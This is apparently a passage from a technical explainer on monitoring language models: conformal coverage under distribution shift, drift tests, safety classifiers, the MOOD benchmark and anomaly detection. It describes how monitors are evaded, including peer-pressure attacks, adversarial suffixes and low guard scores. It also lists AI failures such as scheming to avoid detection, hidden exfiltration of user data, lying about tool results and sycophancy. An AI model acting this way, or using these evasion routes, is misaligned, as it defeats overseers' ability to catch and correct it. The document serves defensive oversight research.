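Saeed and colleagues certified the last two thresholds with the same kind of exact bound that Dong and Shinnou used, so the difference between those rows comes from the score. The learned score also used the gap between the two most likely options and the number of options. Its training and calibration data included two other datasets that stood in for future shifts, an advantage a company may lack. Even so, its error rate exceeded the target in some tests. On the banking queries, even the most confident 5% of the smaller model's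 answers were wrong at least 30% of the time, so a stricter threshold wouldn't have brought the error rate down to the target.

They then removed the correct option from each list, so any answer would be wrong. With the learned score, the smaller model abstained on only 36% of these inputs and the larger one on only 17%.

Adding distance from familiar activations to the score did not solve the problem. Distance alone detected errors with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger one. When Saeed and colleagues included distance in their full score, the number of missed targets across three target levels rose from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one. Large distances were associated with errors on some new tasks but not on others, so the relationship fitted on the two stand-in datasets did not carry over.

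### When the scores change but the questions do not

A change in how the company runs the model can also break exchangeability. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the models and questions the same but varied the numerical precision and the temperature (lower temperatures make output probabilities more extreme). They ran eight models at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5 on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and aimed for 90% conformal coverage. Coverage was 90.2% when they calibrated with the same settings, but averaged 63.9% when they calibrated with other settings, and was 50.8% in the worst case.

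Changing the temperature can remove the correct answer from the prediction set without changing which answer ranks first. Suppose there are two options and the correct one has a raw score 1 below the other. Its probability is 1/(1 + e^0.5) = 0.38 at a temperature of 2, and 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12 at a temperature of 0.5. If a rule calibrated at the higher temperature keeps every option with a probability above 0.3, it would exclude the correct answer at the lower one.

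The damage varied widely between models and datasets, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target. A company that controls its own settings can avoid the problem by recalibrating whenever it changes them. It could also calibrate under every setting it might use and keep the loosest threshold, which preserves the coverage guarantee but makes the prediction sets larger.

Hu and Su studied a change that the company doesn't control. They calibrated four language models on multiple-choice questions that the models answered alone, then showed them the same questions with messages from six invented peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%, because the correct answer dropped out of the prediction set for 19.8% of questions and entered it for only 3.2%. When the peers all gave the correct answer, coverage rose to about 94%.

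An attacker can make this failure hard to detect from average coverage. Hu and Su combined the four models and simulated an attacker who doesn't know the correct answers but targets the 10% of questions on which the system reports the least confidence. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%.

The attack can also keep the system from referring a question to a person. A common policy is to act when the prediction set contains one answer and refer the question otherwise. Hu and Su looked at questions where peer pressure had changed the system's top answer from right to wrong. In 12% of these cases, the set contained only the wrong answer, so the system would have acted on it. The figure was 71% for Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model they tested.

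Reweighting the calibration scores, a standard correction for covariate shift, has no effect if the input is defined as the question, because the questions have not changed. A probe's input is the activation, which the peers' messages do change. A distance score might detect the messages, but Hu and Su didn't test this, and an attacker could vary the messages to avoid detection.

Recalibrating on questions with peer pressure restored coverage to 90%, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. If the system acted only when the set contained a single answer, it would then have acted by itself on 3.6% of questions, compared with 45% when it was calibrated and used without peers.

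## Detecting drift across a stream of inputs

A shift too small to detect in any single input can be obvious in the average of a hundred. Suppose a probe's scores on harmless chats have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the mean then rises to 0.15. A single score of 0.15 is half a standard deviation above the old mean, so no sensible threshold on single inputs would flag it. But the average of 100 scores has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so an average of 0.15 is five standard deviations above the old mean.

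A drift test raises the alarm late, because the probe has already classified the inputs the test needed as evidence. The alarm also applies to the whole batch, so it doesn't show which classifications were wrong, or whether any were. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a trade-off between false alarms and delay, and points out that drift may come from the model, its tools or its refusal policy as well as from users' prompts.

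### Comparing recent scores with old ones

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = the largest value, over all x, of |F_recent(x) − F_ref(x)|

F_recent(x) is the share of recent scores at or below x, and F_ref(x) is the same share for the reference sample. For example, take these scores:

- Reference: 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40
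- Recent: 0.03, 0.09, 0.15, 0.30, 0.60

At x = 0.08, the reference share is 7/10 and the recent share is 1/5. No other x gives a larger gap, so D = 0.5. With so few scores, chance alone often produces a gap this large. With 100 scores in each group, chance would produce a gap above about 0.19 only 5% of the time.

A monitor that repeats the comparison after every input gets many chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a higher threshold. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, sets the threshold by simulation, running the monitor on 50 streams without a shift and taking the 97th percentile of the largest D from each stream. In one experiment with groups of 100 scores, this gave a threshold of 0.292.

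### Comparing embeddings

A test on scores misses any movement at right angles to the probe's weights. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings instead, using a similarity k that is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²)

MMD² = (average k between recent pairs) + (average k between reference pairs) − 2 × (average k between a recent and a reference embedding)

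If nothing has changed, all three averages are about the same, say 0.6, and MMD² is about 0. If the recent embeddings have moved away from the reference embeddings and the last average falls to 0.4, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. To set the threshold, Leong repeatedly splits the reference embeddings at random and measures how large MMD² gets by chance.

With unlimited data, this similarity gives an MMD of zero only when the two distributions are identical. But because k depends on Euclidean distance, in practice a change in a few of several thousand coordinates may barely affect the MMD, as with the Mahalanobis score.

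### Betting against the old distribution

If a company runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate on fresh data every week, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Betting tests avoid this problem. An imaginary bettor starts with one unit of wealth and bets that the mean score has risen. After each score s, the wealth changes as follows:

W_new = W_old · (1 + λ(s − μ₀))

μ₀ is the old mean, and λ is the size of the bet, which the bettor must choose before seeing s. If the mean has not changed, the expected multiplier is 1, so no betting strategy can expect a profit. By a result called Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, however often the company checks. In the opening example, with λ = 2, a run of scores of exactly 0.15 would multiply the wealth by 1.1 each time and take it past 20 after 32 inputs. Real scores vary, which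 slows the growth.

A bettor who started months before the shift may have lost most of the money by the time it arrives. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a standard remedy, which is to start a new one-unit bet at every input and add up the wealth of all the bets:

M_new = (1 + M_old) · (1 + λr)

Here r is the return on the latest input. The guarantee weakens to a bound on the average wait for a false alarm, which is at least 1,000 inputs with a threshold of 1,000. A company with 10,000 chats a day could still get ten false alarms a day. A threshold of 300,000 would limit them to about one a month. If each input after the shift multiplies the wealth by 1.1, the higher threshold raises the delay from about 50 inputs to just over 100, so making false alarms much rarer adds fairly little delay.

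The bettor can also change what it bets on. Zhou and colleagues let it learn a new function f of the input from past data, such as "the text mentions medication", and define r as f(new input) minus the average of f over a calibration set. On three real streams of text or images, adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones with the same false alarm control. When the bettor chose among concepts that a language model had proposed, the alarm also included a description of what had changed, but it did not identify which verdicts were wrong.

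The guarantee is exact only if the bettor knows the old mean. Zhou and colleagues prove that the error disappears as the calibration set grows, and in their experiments 30 examples were enough. Leong simulated streams of 500 inputs with a nominal false alarm limit of 5%. The actual rate was at most 0.8% with a known mean, and up to 4.5% when he estimated the mean from 500 scores.

### Four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift

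Leong tested the KS monitor on four text classifiers that score prompts as safe or unsafe. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small fine-tuned classifiers, while Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (9 billion) are guard models. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind. Leong tested every combination of the four classifiers, five kinds of shift, 20 random seeds and two window sizes, 800 in total.

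The monitor passed in 694 cells, or 86.8%. To pass, it had to raise its first alarm after the shift began and raise none on a matching stream without a shift. It never missed a shift, so the other 106 cells failed because of false alarms. With a window of 100 scores, the mean delay was 39.7 inputs. The table gives the mean delay over both window sizes.

| Kind of new prompt | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
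|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long conversations | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Real jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Adversarial suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

Paraphrases took longest to detect with ShieldGemma, while adversarial suffixes (strings of tokens optimised to fool a classifier) took longest with DeBERTa. A company therefore can't assume that a detection delay measured on one classifier applies to another.

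These results measure how quickly the monitor detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. Most of the new prompts were harmful and all the old ones were harmless, so a classifier that correctly gave the harmful prompts high scores would also have set off the alarm. Some prompts also didn't match their labels, because Leong's program cut every text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless filler in 200 of the 300 long conversations.

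Leong came closer to measuring failure in a smaller experiment, using 22 prompts whose suffixes had caused DeBERTa to wrongly score them as safe. When these prompts were in the stream, the monitor on DeBERTa's scores detected the shift in only 2 of 40 runs, because a successful attack makes the scores look normal. Llama Guard, which the suffixes did not target, gave most of the prompts high scores, and its monitor detected the shift in 14 of 40 runs. The experiment demonstrates the problem, but 22 prompts are too few to establish how common it is.

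Leong also compared the three tests on a subset of the shifts. MMD detected all 120 shifted streams as soon as it had a full window of 100 new inputs. It raised false alarms on 0–10% of unshifted windows, depending on the classifier. The betting test also detected all 120 streams. Its mean delay was 35.7 inputs, compared with 27.5 for KS when both used the same 500 reference scores. An earlier version of the paper reported an advantage for betting on weak shifts, but this came from giving KS a smaller reference sample.

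### Mixed traffic and rare attacks

False alarm rates in the main experiment ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% per 500-prompt stream, but the harmless prompts all came from one dataset. Leong then gave DeBERTa harmless traffic from five sources, including code, creative writing and multi-turn chats. The KS false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic reduced it to 2.6%. The reference sample therefore has to resemble ordinary use, which may be more varied than the data the company used to validate its tool.

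Attacks are also usually rare, whereas the main experiment replaced all the traffic at once. In a simulation, KS needed at least 20% of inputs to be of the new kind before it detected 80% of shifts, and it then took 365 inputs. CUSUM, an older method, is better suited to small, persistent changes. It keeps a running total:

S_new = max(0, S_old + z − 0.5)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the latest score exceeds the old mean. Small excesses build up, and the total returns to zero when scores are normal. CUSUM detected shifts that affected only 4% of inputs, but it took 931 inputs, by which time about 37 of the new prompts would have gone through. Its reliability on mixed traffic is unclear. In one run its false alarm rate approached 100%, in another it stayed below 7%, and Leong could not reconcile the two.

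Drift can show up in how often a model gives each answer. Saeed and colleagues changed how often each answer was correct, without introducing unfamiliar inputs. They compared the model's last 50 answers with the usual frequencies using a chi-squared test, which adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the possible answers. The test detected 95–99% of these shifts, while detectors based on confidence and embeddings missed them. A probe's users can similarly track the share of inputs it flags, though this would have revealed little about the failure of Kramár and colleagues' averaging probe on long prompts.

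### Reweighting the calibration data

After an alarm, a company would like to correct its conformal threshold without collecting new labels. Recall the threshold that rejected 0.5% of English chats and 10.5% of Finnish ones, or 1% overall when 5% of chats were Finnish. If half the chats become Finnish, it will reject 5.5%. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by giving each calibration example the weight

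w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x)

which is how much more common that kind of input has become. Here each English chat gets a weight of 50/95 = 0.53, and each Finnish chat gets 50/5 = 10. The new threshold is the smallest score q at which

(total weight of calibration examples with scores up to q)/(total weight of all calibration examples + weight of the new input) ≥ 1 − α

Weighting restores the guarantee if the weights are correct and the shift is a pure covariate shift. It also reduces the calibration set's effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², from 1,000 chats to about 190 in this example, because the 50 Finnish chats now carry half the total weight.

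The company usually has to estimate the weights. A common method is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and use its odds, P(new)/P(old), as the weight. Leong did this with the safety classifiers' embeddings and limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four classifiers, the method failed silently:

1. The embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 coordinates, but the calibration set had only 300 examples. With that many coordinates, a flat boundary can usually separate two small groups perfectly, even if they come from the same distribution.
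2. The old-or-new classifier therefore decided that every calibration example was certainly old.
3. All 300 weights fell to the minimum of 0.1.
4. Equal weights express no preference for any example, so the method went back to treating them all alike.

The effective sample size was then 300 out of 300. Someone who checked only for a low value, the usual sign of trouble, would have thought the method was working perfectly.

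The target was 90% conformal coverage. The figures below follow from Leong's reported coverage before the shift and the changes after it.

| Classifier | Coverage on jailbreaks: unweighted → weighted | Coverage on paraphrases: unweighted → weighted | Effective sample size (jailbreaks / paraphrases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 82.5% → 98.5% | 39.5% → 78.5% | 88 / 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 79% → 81% | 36.5% → 37% | 300 / 300 |
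| Llama Guard 3 | 54% → 56% | 17.5% → 19% | 300 / 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 69% → 76.5% | 19% → 19.5% | 300 / 300 |

Even the small gains in the last three rows are at least partly an artefact of the weighting. Leong gave the new input a fixed weight of 1, ten times the weight of each calibration example, which raised the threshold slightly regardless of the data.

Reducing the embeddings to their top 32 principal components before estimating the weights largely solved the problem on jailbreaks. Coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard, and from 69.0% without weights to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's gain over the failed weights in the table was only 13 points. With 64 components the weights became useless again for ShieldGemma, and with 128 they were useless for both models.

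High dimension can't be the whole explanation, because DeBERTa and Text-Moderation have the same architecture and the same number of coordinates, yet only Text-Moderation's weights collapsed. In a control experiment, Leong split Text-Moderation's harmless embeddings into two groups at random. The old-or-new classifier got 94% of its training examples right but had an AUROC of 0.53 on examples it hadn't seen, so it had overfit to random differences between the groups.

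The recovered coverage may also be less useful than it seems. Leong's calibration examples were all harmless and his new examples all harmful, so this was not a pure covariate shift and the theory does not guarantee coverage. He also did not measure the size of the prediction sets. With only two labels, a set that contains both always includes the right one, so a tool could reach high coverage by abstaining on nearly every input.

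### Recalibrating as labels arrive

If someone supplies the correct label after each verdict, the tool can adjust its threshold without estimating weights. Adaptive Conformal Inference (ACI) changes the error level α that it uses to set the threshold:

α_new = α_old + γ(α_target − error)

where error is 1 if the last prediction set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise. With a 10% target and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α by 0.009 and makes later sets larger, while each success raises α by 0.001. The two balance when one set in ten misses, even if the inputs keep changing.

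An overseer rarely learns the right answer to every case. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona et al., 2026) studies a tool that either gives a verdict or sends the input to a person for a label, and gets no feedback on its verdicts. The paper's method, OCPQ, sends a small random sample of inputs for labelling and uses each label to score every candidate threshold on that input. Because the sample is random, these scores give an unbiased estimate of how each threshold would perform on the whole stream. OCPQ then favours thresholds that produce small sets of labels containing the correct one.

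Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ on safety prompts with 14 possible labels, one for safe prompts and 13 for kinds of risk. The base classifier was trained only on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 0.785 on those to 0.591 on prompts rewritten to evade safeguards. OCPQ requested labels for about 5% of inputs, while ACI received labels for all of them. ACI produced smaller prediction sets at similar coverage, but Skalse and colleagues describe the difference in size as surprisingly small.

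High coverage on the rewritten prompts required large sets. With OCPQ's target parameter at 0.75 and 64 candidate thresholds, coverage was 72% and the average set contained three labels. Such a set may include both "safe" and a kind of risk, so an overseer can't use it to decide whether to block the prompt.

OCPQ's guarantee is also loose for a stream of this length. With T inputs and K candidate thresholds, expected coverage is at least

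target − (2√(ln K) + 1)/T^(1/3)

For 6,404 prompts and 32 thresholds, the subtracted term is 0.25, so a target of 0.75 guarantees only about 0.5. Reducing that term to 0.01 would take about 100 million inputs. The guarantee covers any stream fixed in advance, including a hostile one, but not a stream that an attacker adapts to the tool's responses.

### Combining detection with adaptation

An ordinary drift test raises an alarm even when the shift does no harm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) is designed to adapt to such shifts and raise an alarm only when adaptation can't handle them. It runs two betting tests at once. One uses only the inputs and measures their distance to their nearest neighbours. The other uses the model's errors. For each new input, it computes a p-value, the share of calibration examples with a larger error. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread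 evenly between 0 and 1. A bet on small p-values multiplies the test's wealth by 1 − (p − 0.5), so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4.

When the input test detects a shift, WATCH begins to reweight the calibration examples, as in weighted conformal prediction. If a change in the mix of inputs fully explains the new errors, the weighted p-values stay evenly spread and the error test remains quiet. The two tests together suggest a diagnosis:

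| Input test | Weighted error test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a shift | Quiet | A mild covariate shift, to which the system has adapted |
| Detects a shift | Alarm | A covariate shift too large for reweighting |
| Quiet | Alarm | Concept shift |

A concept shift that arrives together with new inputs would look like the second row, so that diagnosis is less certain than the third.

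When Prinster and colleagues slightly brightened a minority of test images, an unweighted betting test raised an alarm but WATCH did not. WATCH raised one when they heavily brightened 70% of the images. On three tabular datasets, WATCH detected harmful concept shifts after an average of 116, 190 and 173 inputs, while a test that tracked the rate of missed labels took 537, 603 and 803. The unweighted betting test was about as fast as WATCH, so the speed comes from the betting, and the weights mainly prevent unnecessary alarms.

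WATCH can detect pure concept shift because its error test uses the correct labels, but needing those labels limits its use for oversight. Solozobov notes that even in card fraud, where customers report the errors themselves, labels take days or weeks to arrive. Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH only on tabular data and small images. They also estimate the weights with an old-or-new classifier like the one that failed in Leong's experiments. If the classifier separated old and new inputs perfectly and nothing limited the weights, nearly all the weight would fall on the new input itself. By their formula, that input's p-value would then be little more than the random number they use to break ties, so the error test would not raise an alarm however wrong the model was.

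## Whether the warnings catch failures that a monitor misses

A warning improves oversight if it catches errors the monitor would miss and doesn't raise too many false alarms. Most studies of unfamiliar inputs don't measure this, but *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) does for guard models.

### Seven failures left out of training

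It is hard to find failures that are new to a released guard model, because its developers trained it on a vast amount of safety data. Any new failure that researchers did find would probably end up in the next model's training data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and deliberately left out several known kinds of failure. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests the guard models on seven of these:

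- **Jailbreaks.** The user disguises a harmful request, for example by encoding it.
- **Missing tools.** The assistant claims that a function call worked when it returned an error, or pretends to have a tool that doesn't exist.
- **Hidden tool use.** The assistant makes a call that nobody asked for, such as emailing the user's data to someone else, and doesn't mention it.
- **Insecure code.** The assistant writes code with security holes.
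- **Scheming.** The assistant's written reasoning describes a harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection.
- **Extreme sycophancy.** The assistant flatters the user at the expense of the truth.
- **Controlling.** The assistant subtly pushes the user towards harmful behaviour.

The first four have unfamiliar prompts, and the last three have familiar prompts with unfamiliar responses. The underlying language models' pretraining data probably described many of these failures, so the failures are new only relative to the guard training data.

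Feng and colleagues set each method's threshold so that 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations (about 22) exceeded it, then measured recall on each failure set.

### Adding a warning to the guard's score

One of their warnings is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n)·(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ))

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on safe conversations only, expecting it to have a higher perplexity on unfamiliar ones. The other main warning is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations on a conversation from its activations on safe training conversations, measured at the last layer and last token.

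They combine the scores with a weighted sum:

combined score = guard score + λ · warning score

λ is set to the largest value that doesn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false alarm rate. This rule uses no unfamiliar data, so λ isn't tuned to the failures in the test.

For example, suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold for the combined score is 6:

| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Combined score | Flagged |
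|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and safe | −5 | 60 | 1 | No |
| Jailbreak | 0 | 75 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Insecure code | −8 | 100 | 2 | No |

The insecure code is the least familiar of the three, but its very low guard score cancels the warning. Feng and colleagues describe their proposal as flagging any conversation that looks either unsafe or unfamiliar. A weighted sum does not quite do that, because the guard model can still prevent an alarm by giving an unsafe conversation a very low score.

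### How many misses the warnings caught

These are the recalls for guard models based on Gemma 2 9B:

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
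| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, adding the two warnings to the guard model raises average recall from 31.3% to 39.2%, so the warnings catch about one in nine of the failures that the guard model missed.

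The benefit varied greatly by type of failure. The warnings caught 44% of the jailbreaks and 23% of the scheming that the monitor missed, but almost none of the insecure code or tool deception it missed. Recall on missing tools and insecure code stayed below 6% across all six base models and every method Feng and colleagues tried.

Adding a warning can also cause failures to be missed that the guard model caught on its own. When perplexity was the added warning, recall on hidden tool use fell from 2.8% to 0.1%. Some safe conversations have high perplexity, so the threshold for the combined score has to rise to keep false alarms at 1%. A harmful conversation with ordinary perplexity can then fall below that threshold.

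Feng and colleagues looked at perplexity token by token to see why it helps with sycophancy but not with tool deception. Flattery makes many tokens in a reply surprising, whereas a lie about a failed function call may involve only a few surprising tokens. Suppose a model gives each ordinary token a probability of 0.5, so that a text with only ordinary tokens has a perplexity of 2. If 40 tokens in a 100-token text have a probability of 0.1 instead, its perplexity is 3.8. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token text have a probability of 0.01, its perplexity is 2.16, even though those tokens are far more surprising.

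One remedy is to score only the relevant tokens. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) reports that, in one comparison, the entropy of a model's predictions over the tokens of a tool call detected tool errors with an AUROC of 0.782, while a probe on the model's activations scored 0.575. This might not help with MOOD's missing-tool cases, where the call can be normal and the lie is in the reply.

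Feng and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five guard models, using the highest of the five scores. This works if the models disagree about unfamiliar conversations, but their scores were highly correlated. The ensemble's average recall was 37.1%, slightly below that of a single guard model. (On Qwen2.5 7B, the ensemble was slightly better, at 33.5% compared with 32.0%.)

### How much depends on the set-up

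The gain from Mahalanobis distance depends heavily on which activations it uses. Feng and colleagues compared six options, taking activations from either the guard model or the original pretrained model and using the mean over tokens, the maximum over tokens or the last token. Using the guard model's last token added 6.0 points to average recall, while the other five options added between 0.5 and 1.8. They compared the options on the failure sets, so the result for the best one is probably somewhat optimistic, even though they chose λ without unfamiliar data.

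How much the warnings helped also depended on the permitted false alarm rate. At 0.5%, the guard model's average recall was 33.7%, and adding both warnings raised it to only 35.5%. At 2%, recall rose from 44.1% to 50.2% with both warnings and to 56.3% with Mahalanobis distance alone. In this comparison, the results at a 1% false alarm rate differ from the main ones by up to 1.7 points, so small differences between methods don't mean much.

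### Harmless conversations in Swahili

MOOD includes 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, which does not appear in the guard training data. The guard model flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference sample for the Mahalanobis distance, that rate fell to 7.6%, and average recall on the failure sets stayed at 44.8%.

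A simplified calculation suggests how so few examples can have such a large effect. Suppose the reference sample has 40,000 conversations, and Swahili conversations lie 100 standard deviations from the mean along one direction, which adds 100² = 10,000 to their squared distance. After the company adds 20 Swahili conversations, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to about 1 + (20/40,000) × 10,000 = 6, and the Swahili contribution drops to about 1,700. But the larger variance also shrinks other inputs' distances in that direction, so a new attack 40 of the original standard deviations from the mean would contribute about 270 instead of 1,600.

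The experiment shows that a developer can easily suppress a known source of false alarms after someone has checked that the flagged conversations are harmless. It gives no reason to expect fewer false alarms from the next unfamiliar language or file format. The remaining false alarm rate of 7.6% is also well above the 1% target.

A more serious gap is that Feng and colleagues didn't measure recall on harmful Swahili conversations. The guard model may have flagged no harmless Swahili because it gives low scores to all Swahili. If so, the distance was the only signal that could have caught a harmful Swahili conversation, and the 20 examples may have removed that signal. The unchanged recall doesn't rule this out, because the failure sets don't test Swahili.

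The failure sets also have no harmless counterparts. A harmless encoded puzzle might be as unfamiliar as an encoded jailbreak, and a detector that flagged both would get full credit for catching the jailbreak, with no penalty for flagging the puzzle.

Another of their warnings caused far fewer false alarms. They asked an instruction-tuned model how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable, and added this to the guard's score. This warning flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. It raised average recall to 41.2%, an increase about a third as large as that from perplexity and distance together, but recall on the controlling conversations fell from 82.7% to 77.9%.

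### Distinctions that training may erase

Feng and colleagues suggest that a classifier's activations can lose distinctions that its training did not require. In the guard training data, for example, function calls always succeed and the label is always "safe". The guard model can therefore get every such example right without representing whether a call failed. If it doesn't represent this, a conversation about a failed call will have activations close to those for successful calls, and no distance computed from them will reveal the difference.

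The evidence is a plot of activations from the Qwen2.5 32B guard model along two principal components. Familiar conversations lie mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations lie along the same line, and adding Mahalanobis distance improved recall on them by a smaller proportion than on the others.

But the tool and code conversations lie far from that line, so the guard model's activations did distinguish them from familiar conversations. Recall on these conversations increased the most in relative terms but stayed very low, rising from 0.6% to 3.6% on missing tools and from 0.0% to 3.2% on insecure code. The weighted sum may explain some of these misses better than a failure of the activations to distinguish the conversations.

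The comparison with the pretrained model also counts somewhat against the idea. If guard training had erased the useful distinctions, activations from the model before that training should have worked better. They worked worse, and caught none of the insecure code. (Those activations might retain the distinctions but dilute them among many irrelevant directions.)

### Larger guard models and more varied training data

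A larger guard model also catches more failures. With Qwen2.5, average recall for the guard alone rose from 29.3% at 1.5 billion parameters to 36.0% at 32 billion. The smallest guard with both warnings reached 36.7%, slightly more than the 32-billion-parameter guard alone. This difference comes from scheming, where the small guard already had higher recall without any warnings (35.8% against 24.8%). On the controlling conversations, the large guard alone still had much higher recall than the small guard with warnings (86.3% against 74.2%).

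The trend was less consistent for Gemma 2. At 27 billion parameters, adding both warnings raised average recall only from 40.4% to 40.8%, and Mahalanobis distance alone raised it to 43.0%. All three figures are below the 45.7% that the 9-billion-parameter model reached. Feng and colleagues suspect that the training settings, which they kept the same for every size, didn't suit the largest model.

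They also asked whether more varied training data would make the warnings unnecessary. For each failure set, they trained one guard model on the original data plus all six other failure sets. Some failure sets resemble each other, so they compared this with six separate guards, each trained on the original data plus one of the other sets, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. If the single guard does better, variety itself has probably helped. The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

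| Failure set being tested | Original guard | Any of six separate guards | One guard trained on all six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

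Variety clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool use, but not reliably with the other failures. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single guard, because each of the six separate guards may wrongly flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%.

Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone, which seems right given the results on insecure code. But the extra data helped more than the warnings. The guard trained on all six other sets caught 51.8% of the failures on average, while the original guard with both warnings caught 39.2%. If we leave out the two kinds of tool deception, which resemble each other, the figures are 58.3% and 54.3%. The experiment doesn't show how much the warnings would add to the better-trained guard.

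### Detecting an unusual way of answering

Mechanistic anomaly detection, an idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, looks for cases where a model reaches its output by an unusual internal process. A developer collects examples of behaviour they trust, then flags new cases whose internal features differ from those of the trusted ones. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on models with a known quirk:

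1. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned someone like "Alice", and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it mentioned someone like "Bob".
2. They fitted detectors to the model's internal features on easy Alice questions.
3. They tested whether the detectors could separate Bob questions from Alice questions, using only hard questions and new names.

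The third step makes even the normal test cases somewhat unfamiliar, so a detector has to flag the quirk without flagging cases just because the questions are harder or the names are new. An earlier version used only two names, Alice and Bob. EleutherAI, the research group behind both versions, reports an average AUROC of 0.95 on the earlier one, but a detector could do well there just by recognising the name.

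One of the detectors in the new version was the local outlier factor, which compares how densely the trusted activations surround a new activation with how densely they surround its nearest neighbours. Combining the scores from several layers gave these AUROCs:

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 |
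| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.919 |
| Squaring | not reported | 0.915 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.846 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.658 | 0.488 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.572 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.558 |

The detector was nearly perfect on most of the arithmetic and often close to chance elsewhere. Some of the low scores aren't real misses, because Llama hadn't learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on hemisphere or science questions, which left little to detect. But Llama had learned to treat them differently on population and sentiment questions, and the detector still failed there.

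Johnston and colleagues conclude that detection was generally worse on Llama, the more capable model, averaging 0.762 compared with 0.846 on Mistral. They say they excluded tasks on which a model hadn't learned the quirk, but these averages include them. Without those tasks (hemispheres and science questions for Llama, modular addition for Mistral), the averages are 0.81 and 0.83, so most of the gap disappears.

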